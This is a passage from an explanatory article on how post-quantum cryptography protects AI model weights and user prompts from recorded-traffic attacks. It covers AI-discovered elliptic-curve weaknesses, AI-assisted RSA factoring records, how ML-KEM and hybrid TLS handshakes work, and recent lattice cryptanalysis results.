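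Reliability is a further obstacle. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company Quantinuum reached a record low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000, on its Helios processor. The newer design that Guang and colleagues cite has to keep about 1,450 logical qubits intact through 39 million gates, so the error rate per qubit per gate must stay well below one in 57 billion.

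None of this gives a reliable date. Pappalardo and colleagues expect a test run of their RSA-2048 attack to become practical "in a few years", but their employer builds such machines. Both the hardware and the algorithms are improving. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, assuming the same type of hardware. For planning, 2031 is a reasonable early date for an attack on elliptic curves and 2036 a later one, though both are guesses.

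The first such machine would also have limited capacity. With forward secrecy, every connection has its own key exchange, so the attacker must break each one separately. At 18 minutes per key, one machine could break 80 keys a day, or about 29,000 a year. In an earlier design, attacking several keys together cut the computation needed per key to a quarter, but even with that saving, one machine could not decrypt the traffic of millions of users.

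The terabyte of weights would be an easier target. If it crossed the link in one TLS connection, a single run would decrypt all of it, because TLS derives each later key in a connection from the earlier ones. If the developer had split it across 100 parallel connections, the attacker would need 100 runs, or about 30 hours.

### Weaknesses found by AI

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of unreleased models had led each of them, independently of the other, to flaws in cryptographic methods now used to secure internet traffic. These flaws are mathematical rather than programming errors, so they affect every correct implementation. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The findings are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the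 structures behind the main post-quantum methods.

The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also did not say how much computing power an attack would take, which is what anyone whose traffic has been recorded most needs to know.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The centre said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, but Whitehouse saw no immediate threat. Before the companies' statement, experts had said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

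Outside experts suspect that the announcement concerns elliptic curves. The security consultancy Latacora, in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), agreed with the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that it probably means an advance against common curves such as P-256 and Curve25519, which most TLS connections have used for key exchange. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reached a similar conclusion from the NSA's advice of 2 December. The agency told operators who could not yet switch to post-quantum methods to use its approved list from 2015. That list excludes P-256 but includes larger curves and long RSA keys, so the discovery presumably does not break them.

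Press reports are consistent with this. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 7 December that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Its unnamed sources said that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced the finding in November. According to a Slashdot summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the flaw affects only one version of the method and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

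Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, gave broader advice that organisations should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He may have been speaking from caution rather than knowledge of a flaw in RSA, since Wang cites a *Financial Times* report that the discovery does not affect RSA. Elliptic curves are the more likely target, but neither company has confirmed this.

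Even if the suspicion is right, the new method may still be too slow to decrypt a recording. The best publicly known conventional attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. If the new method cuts that to 2^100, a computer doing a trillion steps per second would still need 40 billion years. If it takes 2^70 steps, the same computer would need 37 years, and a hundred of them would need less than five months. It also matters whether an attacker can reuse most of the work for other keys, as with Logjam, or has to start again for each connection.

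AI has also sped up conventional attacks on RSA, so far through better engineering. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that this record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and used idle machines.

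Weis said that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, that takes roughly 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key. The factoring records therefore matter for traffic recorded from old systems with short keys, but they bring nobody close to breaking RSA-2048.

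### How long each kind of data has to stay secret

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether an organisation is moving to new cryptography in time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the organisation needs to replace its vulnerable encryption, and z the years until someone can break that encryption. The data is at risk if x + y > z. The organisation sends its last vulnerable message y years from now, and that message must stay secret for another x years. If someone can break the encryption before then, they can read the message while it is still supposed to be secret.

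Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, so about half a year is a reasonable estimate of y for a leading developer. A partner or supplier might take three years. The secrecy times below are cautious assumptions.

| Data | Secrecy time (x) | x + y, half-year migration | x + y, three-year migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 years | 2.5 | 5 |
| Algorithmic insights | 4 years | 4.5 | 7 |
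| Private training data | 10 years | 10.5 | 13 |
| Personal prompts | 50 years | 50.5 | 53 |

**Weights.** Two years is a generous estimate of how long a model's weights keep their commercial value, because competitors release better models within months. If a quantum attack arrives in five years, a developer that migrates in half a year has 2.5 years to spare, while one that takes three years has no margin. If the AI-discovered weakness leads to a practical attack within a year, z is at most 1 and even the faster developer's weights are at risk.

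**Algorithmic insights.** A training method can stay useful for longer than the model that first used it, but it stops being secret when others rediscover it, someone publishes it or employees take it to a new job. If a method stays secret for four years, the fast developer is just safe from a quantum attack in 2031, but the slow one falls two years short. Both are safe if the attack comes in 2036.

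How long data must stay secret varies more within training data than between the other categories. Text from public websites needs no secrecy. A company's internal documents or a licensed dataset might need to stay secret for ten years, in which case even a fast migration would finish slightly too late to protect them from an attack in 2036. Medical records in a training set need as much protection as personal prompts.

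**Prompts.** Most prompts no longer matter after a few days, but some stay sensitive for a lifetime, and the encryption has to protect all of them equally. With a secrecy time of 50 years, prompts fail the test for any plausible date. Faster migration does not change that result, but it reduces the damage, because each year of delay gives an attacker another year of prompts to record.

Switching to post-quantum encryption can't protect traffic that someone recorded before the switch. The risk for that traffic depends on whether the data will still be valuable when a quantum computer can decrypt it. A connection that already combines an elliptic curve with a sound post-quantum method is safe from both Shor's algorithm and a flaw in the curve.

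### Are weights a prime target for recording?

Weights are worth recording because training a model costs far more than tapping a fibre and buying a portable drive. A capable model may also have dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws or helping with biological weapons, which its developer restricts through safeguards that a thief with the weights can remove. Breaking a single key may be enough to expose a complete model, whereas prompts are spread over millions of connections.

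The main argument against worrying about recorded model weights is that they become outdated. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with freely downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In cybersecurity, where dangerous skills matter more, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. For example, a thief who recorded GPT-4's encrypted weights when it came out in March 2023 and decrypted them today would have a model worse than many that anyone can download for free.

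Old weights may keep some value because they could help an attacker study the design of a developer's later models, or look for inputs that also defeat a successor's safeguards. The gap between private and published models could also widen if developers keep their strongest models private or stop publishing weights. But a state that wants a current model has faster options than waiting for a quantum computer, such as bribery, social engineering or known software flaws.

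Some recorded weight transfers would be hard to decrypt even with a powerful quantum computer. Google's internal ALTS protocol already includes a post-quantum key exchange. On some MACsec links, staff install a symmetric key on the devices at both ends, so a recording contains no public-key exchange to attack.

Weights are a prime target for theft, but a poor target for recording if the traffic might stay unreadable until the 2030s. That would change if an attack became practical in the next year or two, so the December discovery matters more for weights than the quantum estimates do. Prompts are a better target for an eavesdropper willing to wait. A billion exchanges of 10 kilobytes each take up only 10 terabytes. The eavesdropper would have to break each connection separately, but this is less of an obstacle on links between data centres, where a single encrypted tunnel can carry many users'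 prompts under one key exchange.

### Is anyone recording AI traffic?

No public evidence shows that anyone is recording encrypted AI traffic to decrypt it later. The argument that this happens is based on what intelligence agencies have done with other traffic.

The taps on Google's and Yahoo's links show that a state can reach this kind of cable, but that traffic was unencrypted, so the agencies could read it at once. Internal NSA rules from 2009, which the *Guardian* published in June 2013, let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. The rules therefore allowed it to record traffic and decrypt it later, although they predate today's AI industry.

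Wang goes further and says he suspects the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015, in which case it and its allies may already be able to decrypt selected recordings. This fits the agency's decision to drop P-256 that year, but the agency may have had other reasons for preferring longer keys. Whitehouse also describes the discovery as new, which counts against Wang's suspicion.

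The lack of direct evidence of recording is not very reassuring, because an eavesdropper can copy light from a fibre without interrupting the traffic, and the theft becomes visible only if someone uses or leaks the result. Cost limits how much an eavesdropper can keep. A 400-gigabit-per-second link running at full capacity carries about 4.3 million gigabytes a day, or more than 1.5 billion gigabytes a year. Even a state would probably have to choose which connections to store before it could read any of them.

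## How does post-quantum cryptography protect a connection?

Post-quantum cryptography changes how two machines agree on a key and leaves most of the connection as it was. AES still encrypts the weights. But an eavesdropper who recorded the connection would have to solve a different mathematical problem to get the AES key, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on a conventional or quantum computer.

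The main new method is ML-KEM. NIST chose it through a public competition that began in 2016 and drew 82 candidates, and defined it in the *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024). Its security depends on the learning with errors problem, which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005.

### Slightly wrong equations

Learning with errors means finding secret numbers from many linear equations, each slightly wrong. Suppose machine A's secret is x = 23 and y = 58. To keep the numbers small, we use only the last two digits of every result (the remainder after division by 100), so 5,733 becomes 33. A picks random coefficients, calculates each result and adds a small random error.

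| Equation | Exact result | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14x + 37y | 68 | +1 | 69 |
| 62x + 9y | 48 | −1 | 47 |
| 45x + 81y | 33 | +2 | 35 |
| 28x + 53y | 18 | −2 | 16 |

A publishes the equations with the results in the last column and keeps everything else secret. If the results were exact, an eavesdropper could find x and y with school algebra. They could multiply the top equation by 62 and the one below it by 14, then subtract one from the other to eliminate x. With the published results, these steps give 68y = 20, but the correct value of 68y is 44. Multiplying the equations also multiplied their errors, so the result is about as far off as a random guess.

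Machine B can use the published equations to send A one secret bit without knowing x or y:

1. B picks some of the equations at random, say all except 62x + 9y, and adds them up. The result is 87x + 71y = 20.
2. To send a 0, B leaves the 20 as it is. To send a 1, B adds 50, which is half of 100. B wants to send a 1, so it transmits the numbers 87, 71 and 70.
3. A puts its secret into the left side: 87 × 23 + 71 × 58 = 2,001 + 4,118 = 6,119, which becomes 19.
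4. A subtracts this from the last number it received. 70 − 19 = 51 is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If B had sent a 0, A would have got 20 − 19 = 1, which is close to 0.

The errors in four equations add up to at most 8, and A would misread the bit only if their total reached 25. An eavesdropper sees 87, 71 and 70 but cannot tell whether 70 is nearly right or about 50 too high.

### From one bit to ML-KEM

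The small example is easy to break, because an eavesdropper can try all 10,000 possible pairs of x and y. ML-KEM-768, the version that NIST recommends by default, has 768 secret numbers between −2 and 2, which allows more than 10^536 combinations. The best attacks improve on guessing by treating the equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and searching for the grid point closest to the published results. NIST holds that breaking ML-KEM-768 takes at least as much computing as finding a 192-bit AES key.

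With 768 unknowns, A would have to publish 768 equations with 768 random coefficients each, or about 885 kilobytes. ML-KEM avoids this by grouping the numbers into polynomials. For example, multiplying a + bX by the secret s + tX and replacing X² with −1 gives (as − bt) + (bs + at)X. This produces two equations in s and t from only two random numbers, a and b, instead of the four random coefficients they would otherwise need. ML-KEM does the same with polynomials of 256 coefficients, so each random polynomial gives 256 equations.

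Three parameters define the size of the problem in ML-KEM-768. Each polynomial has n = 256 coefficients. The rank is 3, so the secret consists of three polynomials, or 768 numbers. The modulus is 3329, so every result is a remainder between 0 and 3,328 and fits in 12 bits. The exchange has three steps:

1. **Key generation.** A expands a random 32-byte seed into nine polynomials, arranged in three rows of three. It picks three secret polynomials and three error polynomials, all with coefficients from −2 to 2. It multiplies the nine polynomials by the secret and adds the errors. The results take up 1,152 bytes, and with the seed they form a public key of 1,184 bytes.
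2. **Encapsulation.** B picks 32 random bytes, which are 256 bits. It hashes them together with a fingerprint of A's public key to produce the shared secret and all the random numbers for the encryption. B then combines A's equations much as in the example, but multiplies them by small random polynomials and adds errors of its own. The last polynomial has one coefficient for each bit, and B adds 1,665, about half of 3,329, wherever the bit is 1. It rounds off the numbers to save space and sends 1,088 bytes.
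3. **Decapsulation.** A uses its secret to recover the 256 bits and hashes them in the same way, which gives it the same shared secret.

The errors could add up and corrupt a bit, but NIST puts the chance at 2^−164.8, less than one in 10^49.

A also has to guard against messages that B would never send. In the small example, an attacker could send the numbers 1, 0 and v, raise v step by step from 0, and observe from A's behaviour whether it reads a 0 or a 1. A calculates v − 23, so the bit changes when v reaches 48 and the result is 25, halfway between the values for 0 and 1. The attacker then subtracts 25 from 48 to get x. To prevent this, A in ML-KEM repeats B's encryption with the bits it recovered and compares the result with the message it received. A correctly made message matches exactly, because B derives all its random numbers from those bits. If the message doesn't match, A continues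 with an unrelated random-looking secret and reports no error, so the attacker learns nothing about the key.

Polynomials also save time. Multiplying two of them term by term takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 multiplications. ML-KEM uses the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to turn each polynomial into 128 short pieces. The computer multiplies matching pieces and converts the results back into a single polynomial, which takes about 3,600 multiplications in total. The transform works because 3329 is prime and one more than a multiple of 256.

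The regular structure that makes ML-KEM compact might also help an attacker. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent quantum algorithms exploit this structure, but only for polynomials far longer than ML-KEM's, which have 256 coefficients.

### The hybrid handshake

Browsers and servers usually combine ML-KEM with X25519, which is Diffie–Hellman on the elliptic curve Curve25519. An attacker has to break both to get the key. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define the combination for TLS. When data centre A connects to data centre B to send the weights, the handshake works like this:

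1. A generates a fresh ML-KEM-768 key pair and a fresh X25519 key pair. Its opening message contains both public keys, 1,184 + 32 = 1,216 bytes.
2. B checks that every number in the ML-KEM key is within the allowed range, then runs the encapsulation step. It replies with the 1,088-byte ciphertext and its own 32-byte X25519 value, 1,120 bytes in total.
3. Each side now has two shared secrets of 32 bytes, one from each method. It joins them into a single 64-byte secret, with the ML-KEM part first.
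4. TLS derives the AES keys from the 64 bytes and a fingerprint of the messages so far. From here on, the connection works as it did before.

If the newly discovered weakness lets someone break Curve25519, they can work out half of the 64 bytes, but they still can't derive the AES keys without the other half. Breaking ML-KEM instead would reveal only the other half. The order of the two halves doesn't affect security. It follows a US certification rule that requires the first secret to come from an approved method.

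If both methods in the combination take their random numbers from the same faulty generator, a leak through one can weaken the other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that joining two secrets in this way isn't necessarily safe in other protocols, because the proof relies on TLS including the whole message history in its calculation. If one side doesn't support the hybrid method, the two machines normally fall back to an older key exchange, so a developer has to check which key exchange its connections use. It can switch off the fallback for transfers between its own data centres.

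### What the larger messages cost

| Key exchange | A sends | B sends |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes |

Switching from X25519 to the hybrid adds 2,272 bytes per connection. That is about two billionths of the one-terabyte file, and the 400-gigabit link carries the extra bytes in 45 nanoseconds. Even if the developer splits the file across 100 connections, the extra data totals less than a quarter of a megabyte.

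The key exchange adds proportionally more data to short requests. A program that opens a new connection for every 1,000-byte prompt would exchange more than twice as much key material as prompt text. If a service handles a billion 10-kilobyte exchanges a day, each on its own connection, the hybrid key exchange adds 2.3 terabytes to the 10 terabytes sent daily. The larger opening message also tends to need a second network packet, which gives it more chances to get lost on a slow or unreliable connection.

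The usual way to reduce this extra data is to keep connections open. If a user sends 20 prompts over the same connection, the extra 2,272 bytes average out to about 114 per prompt. At an ordinary 100 megabits per second, all 2,272 bytes take only about a fifth of a millisecond to send, too little for someone waiting for a language model's answer to notice.

### Why signatures are changing more slowly

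In the hybrid handshake, B still typically proves its identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. Fixing this is less urgent than fixing the key exchange, because an attacker posing as B must forge the signature while A is connecting. A quantum computer built in 2031 therefore can't interfere with a transfer that finished in 2026. Ryan gives this as the reason ML-KEM is already in wide use while post-quantum signatures are not.

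Some signatures, though, have to resist forgery for much longer than a connection lasts. Developers sign software updates, and they can sign model files so that data centre B can check the weights before loading them. An attacker who could forge that signature could pass off altered weights as genuine, even without breaking the encryption on the link. Latacora advises starting with the devices that are hardest to update, because they will accept forged updates for as long as they trust the old method.

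According to Cloudflare, Google gives quantum-safe authentication priority over protecting traffic from being recorded now and decrypted later. Cloudflare takes this as a sign that Google is worried about a quantum attack as soon as 2030. A working attack on signatures would let an intruder take over systems immediately, whereas decrypting old recordings only exposes what they contain.

NIST issued two post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, on the same day as ML-KEM (Federal Register, *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards*, 2024).

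ML-DSA uses noisy equations again. The signer's public key consists of random coefficients M and the results t = Ms + e, where s is the secret and e the errors. To sign a message, the signer:

1. picks fresh random numbers y, calculates My and rounds it off;
2. hashes the rounded result together with the message to get a number c;
3. publishes c and z = y + cs.

Anyone can check the signature by calculating Mz − ct. This equals My − ce, which is so close to My that it rounds to the same result and gives the same c. Someone who doesn't know s can't find a suitable z. The random y hides the secret, but some values of z would still reveal a little about it. The signer throws those away and tries again, so a signature takes about four or five attempts on average.

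SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer picks two secret numbers for each bit of a message and publishes their hashes. To sign, it reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1, and anyone can hash the revealed numbers and check them against the published hashes. Each key can safely sign only one message. SLH-DSA uses more compact versions of this scheme and organises an enormous number of keys in trees of hashes, so that the public key is little more than the hash at the top. Signatures are long because each one includes the revealed numbers and the path up the trees.

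| Signature method | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s (small) | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128f (fast) | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-256s (small) | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-256f (fast) | 64 bytes | 49,856 bytes |

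These sizes hardly matter for a model file. The developer hashes the terabyte file and signs the hash once, so even the longest signature in the table adds only 50 kilobytes.

Websites have a harder problem, because a browser typically receives five signatures and two public keys with each new connection. The signatures are the server's own, those on its certificate and on the certificate of the organisation that issued it, and two from public logs of certificates. Together, the signatures and keys take up 448 bytes with P-256 and would take up 14,724 bytes with ML-DSA-44. A server normally sends only about 14,600 bytes before waiting for the browser to confirm receipt, so many connections would need an extra round trip.

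Engineers are developing Merkle tree certificates to reduce the data a server must send to prove its identity. The issuer adds each certificate to a public log, arranges the log as a tree of hashes and signs only the top hash. Each certificate then needs only a short proof that it belongs to the tree. For a log of a million certificates, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Browsers download the signed top hashes separately and reuse them. The server still has to send its public key and one signature, so the total would be about 4,400 bytes with ML-DSA-44.

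Cloudflare has tested the design with Google's Chrome browser and aims to be ready to issue such certificates by the end of March 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Chrome must still approve Cloudflare as an issuer before the browser will trust these certificates. NIST is considering nine more signature methods, but Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* recommends using ML-DSA for now.

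### How widely is it used?

Most web browsing already uses a post-quantum key exchange. Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and its *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the share of human traffic to its network using post-quantum encryption passed half in October 2025. That share had reached 73 per cent by December 2026. Chrome has supported the hybrid method by default since version 131 and Firefox since version 132, so many users got it through an ordinary update.

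Automated requests are less likely than human ones to use post-quantum encryption. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports Cloudflare figures showing that 57.3 per cent of all requests, including those from bots, used it in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0 per cent a year earlier. Bots made 35.5 per cent of the requests. If about 70 per cent of human requests were protected, as Cloudflare found in September, then only about a third of bot requests were. This matters for AI services because much of their traffic comes from other companies' software, which may use older encryption libraries than a browser does.

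Encryption between the browser and Cloudflare also covers only part of the route, because Cloudflare opens a separate connection when it fetches something from the website's own server. In September 2026, about 15 per cent of those servers supported the hybrid method. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) cautions against comparing this with the 70 per cent, which is a share of requests rather than servers. A few busy servers could account for much of the traffic. The low figure still means that a prompt can have post-quantum protection on its way to Cloudflare and lose it on the way to the company that runs the model.

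Google has its post-quantum ALTS, and Amazon supports the hybrid method in CloudFront, its service for delivering web content. In April 2026, Cloudflare made hybrid ML-KEM generally available for IPsec tunnels and confirmed that it works with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet (Cloudflare, 2026). OpenSSH, which engineers use to log in to servers and copy files between them, also supports ML-KEM.

There seem to be no published figures on how widely AI services use post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* has a tool that connects to any public server and shows which key exchange it uses. Cloudflare has switched on the hybrid method for every website it serves, so an AI company that uses its network gets it for the first part of the route. But outside tests can't show how a developer encrypts weights sent between its own data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI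 are still migrating, so some of their systems presumably rely on the older methods.

### A test at 100 gigabits per second

Lawo, Abu Bakar and colleagues, in *Future Data Centers*, tested post-quantum encryption on the kind of hardware that AI data centres use. Three of the seven researchers work for NVIDIA. They connected two NVIDIA network cards, each with its own processor and a speed of 100 gigabits per second, by optical fibre. The cards set up an IPsec tunnel in these steps:

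1. They opened an ordinary authenticated connection, which supplied a conventional key.
2. They exchanged post-quantum signatures, using Dilithium (the basis of ML-DSA) and Falcon, a more compact method that NIST has also selected.
3. They agreed on a second key with Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM.
4. They combined the two keys, so that the result is safe if either one is, and used it for AES-256 encryption in the cards' hardware.

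A traffic generator then sent packets of different sizes through the tunnel.

| Packet size | Speed |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 34 Gbit/s |
| 128 bytes | 58 Gbit/s |
| 256 bytes | 73 Gbit/s |
| 512 bytes | 95 Gbit/s |
| 1,024 bytes and above | 100 Gbit/s |

The tunnel therefore ran at full speed with packets of the size used in a large file transfer. The slowdown with small packets probably has little to do with post-quantum cryptography, since the cards have to process a header and a tag for every packet whichever key exchange they use. The cards replaced their key every ten minutes or after 2^30 AES blocks, about 17 gigabytes. At 100 gigabits per second, the terabyte of weights would take 80 seconds to transfer and reach that data limit 58 times. The 58 hybrid key exchanges would add only about 130 kilobytes.

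The researchers also ran each post-quantum operation 10,000 times on several processors. Kyber was about as fast as conventional key exchange. Falcon took roughly a thousand times as long as Dilithium to generate keys, so they recommend Dilithium for data centres and Falcon where short signatures matter more. In a separate test, a small computer connected over Wi-Fi reached just under half a gigabit per second.

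The paper is about confidential AI training, but the researchers did not train a model. They write that a training job sets up millions of IPsec connections per second, but their speed test measured traffic between one pair of cards. The test shows that post-quantum key exchange doesn't slow down a long transfer, such as sending the weights. It provides much less evidence about a training cluster, where small delays add up over many short exchanges. The server also passes its data to the network card unencrypted, so the tunnel doesn't protect the weights from someone who controls the server.

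## How far can the post-quantum standards be trusted, and how fast must they be adopted?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all produced with unreleased versions of its Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that weakens the theoretical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards. Two days later the NSA urged operators of sensitive US systems to adopt them faster. This advice is consistent with the new result, because nobody can use the algorithm against ML-KEM in practice, and a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the elliptic curves that ML-KEM replaces.

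### What the new algorithm does

According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic sent drafts to the US government and to independent cryptographers on 16 November. Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of the resources the attack requires.

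The papers deal with structured and unstructured lattices. In a structured lattice, the equations come in related groups. In ML-KEM, for example, one random polynomial supplies 256 equations. In an unstructured lattice, every coefficient is independent. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks ignore the structure, on the assumption that both kinds are equally hard to break. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the structure.

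For polynomials with n coefficients and a fixed rank (the number of polynomials in the secret), its running time grows roughly as n^(log n). This quasi-polynomial growth is eventually faster than any fixed power of n, such as n³, but much slower than 2^n.

The result is asymptotic, so it describes how the number of steps grows as n becomes very large. Asymptotic results leave out constants, which can matter most at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(10 log₂ n), with the 10 chosen only for illustration. At n = 512, the new attack takes 2^810 steps and the old one takes 2^512, so the new attack is slower at that size even though it needs fewer steps once n passes roughly 1,000.

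| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^640 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,440 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^2,560 |

The new attack wins easily for large n, but at n = 256 it is hopelessly slower than the old one.

ML-KEM always uses n = 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising the rank, from 2 in ML-KEM-512 to 4 in ML-KEM-1024. A higher rank increases the computation Anthropic's attack needs, because the exponent also contains a polynomial in the rank. If the 10 in the example applied to rank 2 and grew with the square of the rank, the attack at n = 256 would take 2^640 operations at rank 2 and 2^2,560 at rank 4.

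CIRG used AI models to optimise the real attack and estimate how many operations it would need. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. A machine that had done a trillion operations per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 2^99. By comparison, the newer design for breaking Bitcoin's elliptic curve needs 39 million Toffoli gates, or about 2^25.

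A third standard, FN-DSA, uses lattices closer to the kind that the algorithm handles well. It is based on the signature method Falcon and reaches its higher security level by raising n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan writes that even these sizes are much smaller than the attack requires.

The algorithm will probably become more efficient. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but leaves open whether they will ever make the standards easier to break. Before the paper came out, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He added in an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the required computation also grows exponentially in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on encryption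 may therefore depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part of the algorithm.

### Attacks that need no quantum computer

Anthropic found no better conventional attack on any mainstream lattice method. Other researchers have found some, but only in theory. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that are "slightly subexponential", meaning the computation they need grows a little more slowly than 2^n. These attacks build on an October 2026 result in which an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that no algorithm can solve certain large logic puzzles much faster than by trying every combination.

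*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes one attack of this kind. The paper lists ChatGPT as the author, with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack translates the noisy equations into a large network of yes-or-no constraints and then applies OpenAI's method to the network. The paper does not claim that the attack is practical.

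OpenAI's method saves no work on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version that achieves the main result tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. An attack that depends on this method therefore gains nothing at ML-KEM's size.

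The case for the security of unstructured lattices has also weakened slightly. Hu (2026) proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* that a conventional computer can solve some versions of the unstructured problem with n unknowns in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The divisor ln ln n grows extremely slowly, from about 1.9 for 768 unknowns to only about 3 for a billion. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

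### How much should confidence fall?

Anthropic said that its algorithm had reduced the company's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report that Tsai also quotes. Anthropic still ranks both among the strongest public-key methods available. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. NIST also said that it and cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections because AI tools are improving so quickly.

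The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers these papers and Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on such lattices meaningful evidence for the security of cryptography based on them. The strength of the evidence from that failure depends on how much effort went into the models' search, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they spent on each.

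That kind of evidence may become scarcer. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI oppose restrictions, pointing out that American companies aren't the only ones that can do such research. If the halt lasts, the public will learn less about whether ML-KEM withstands the newest models, while foreign laboratories can keep looking for attacks.

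Aaronson had asked years earlier why NIST preferred structured lattices when larger keys would have allowed a safer design, and he never got a fully satisfying answer. The usual answer is efficiency. Small keys made it easy for browsers and cloud companies to switch on ML-KEM for most of their users, and a slower standard might have left much of that traffic protected by elliptic curves alone. But efficiency doesn't justify using structured lattices everywhere, since many connections could easily carry larger keys.

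Nothing in Anthropic's papers suggests that ML-KEM will fail within the two years that matter for model weights. Its protection of personal prompts is less certain, because nobody can say with much confidence whether the mathematical problem it relies on, which dates from 2005, will still be hard to solve after 50 years of research increasingly done by AI.

CIRG still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would leave data protected by methods that quantum computers could break with far fewer resources.

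### What a backup costs

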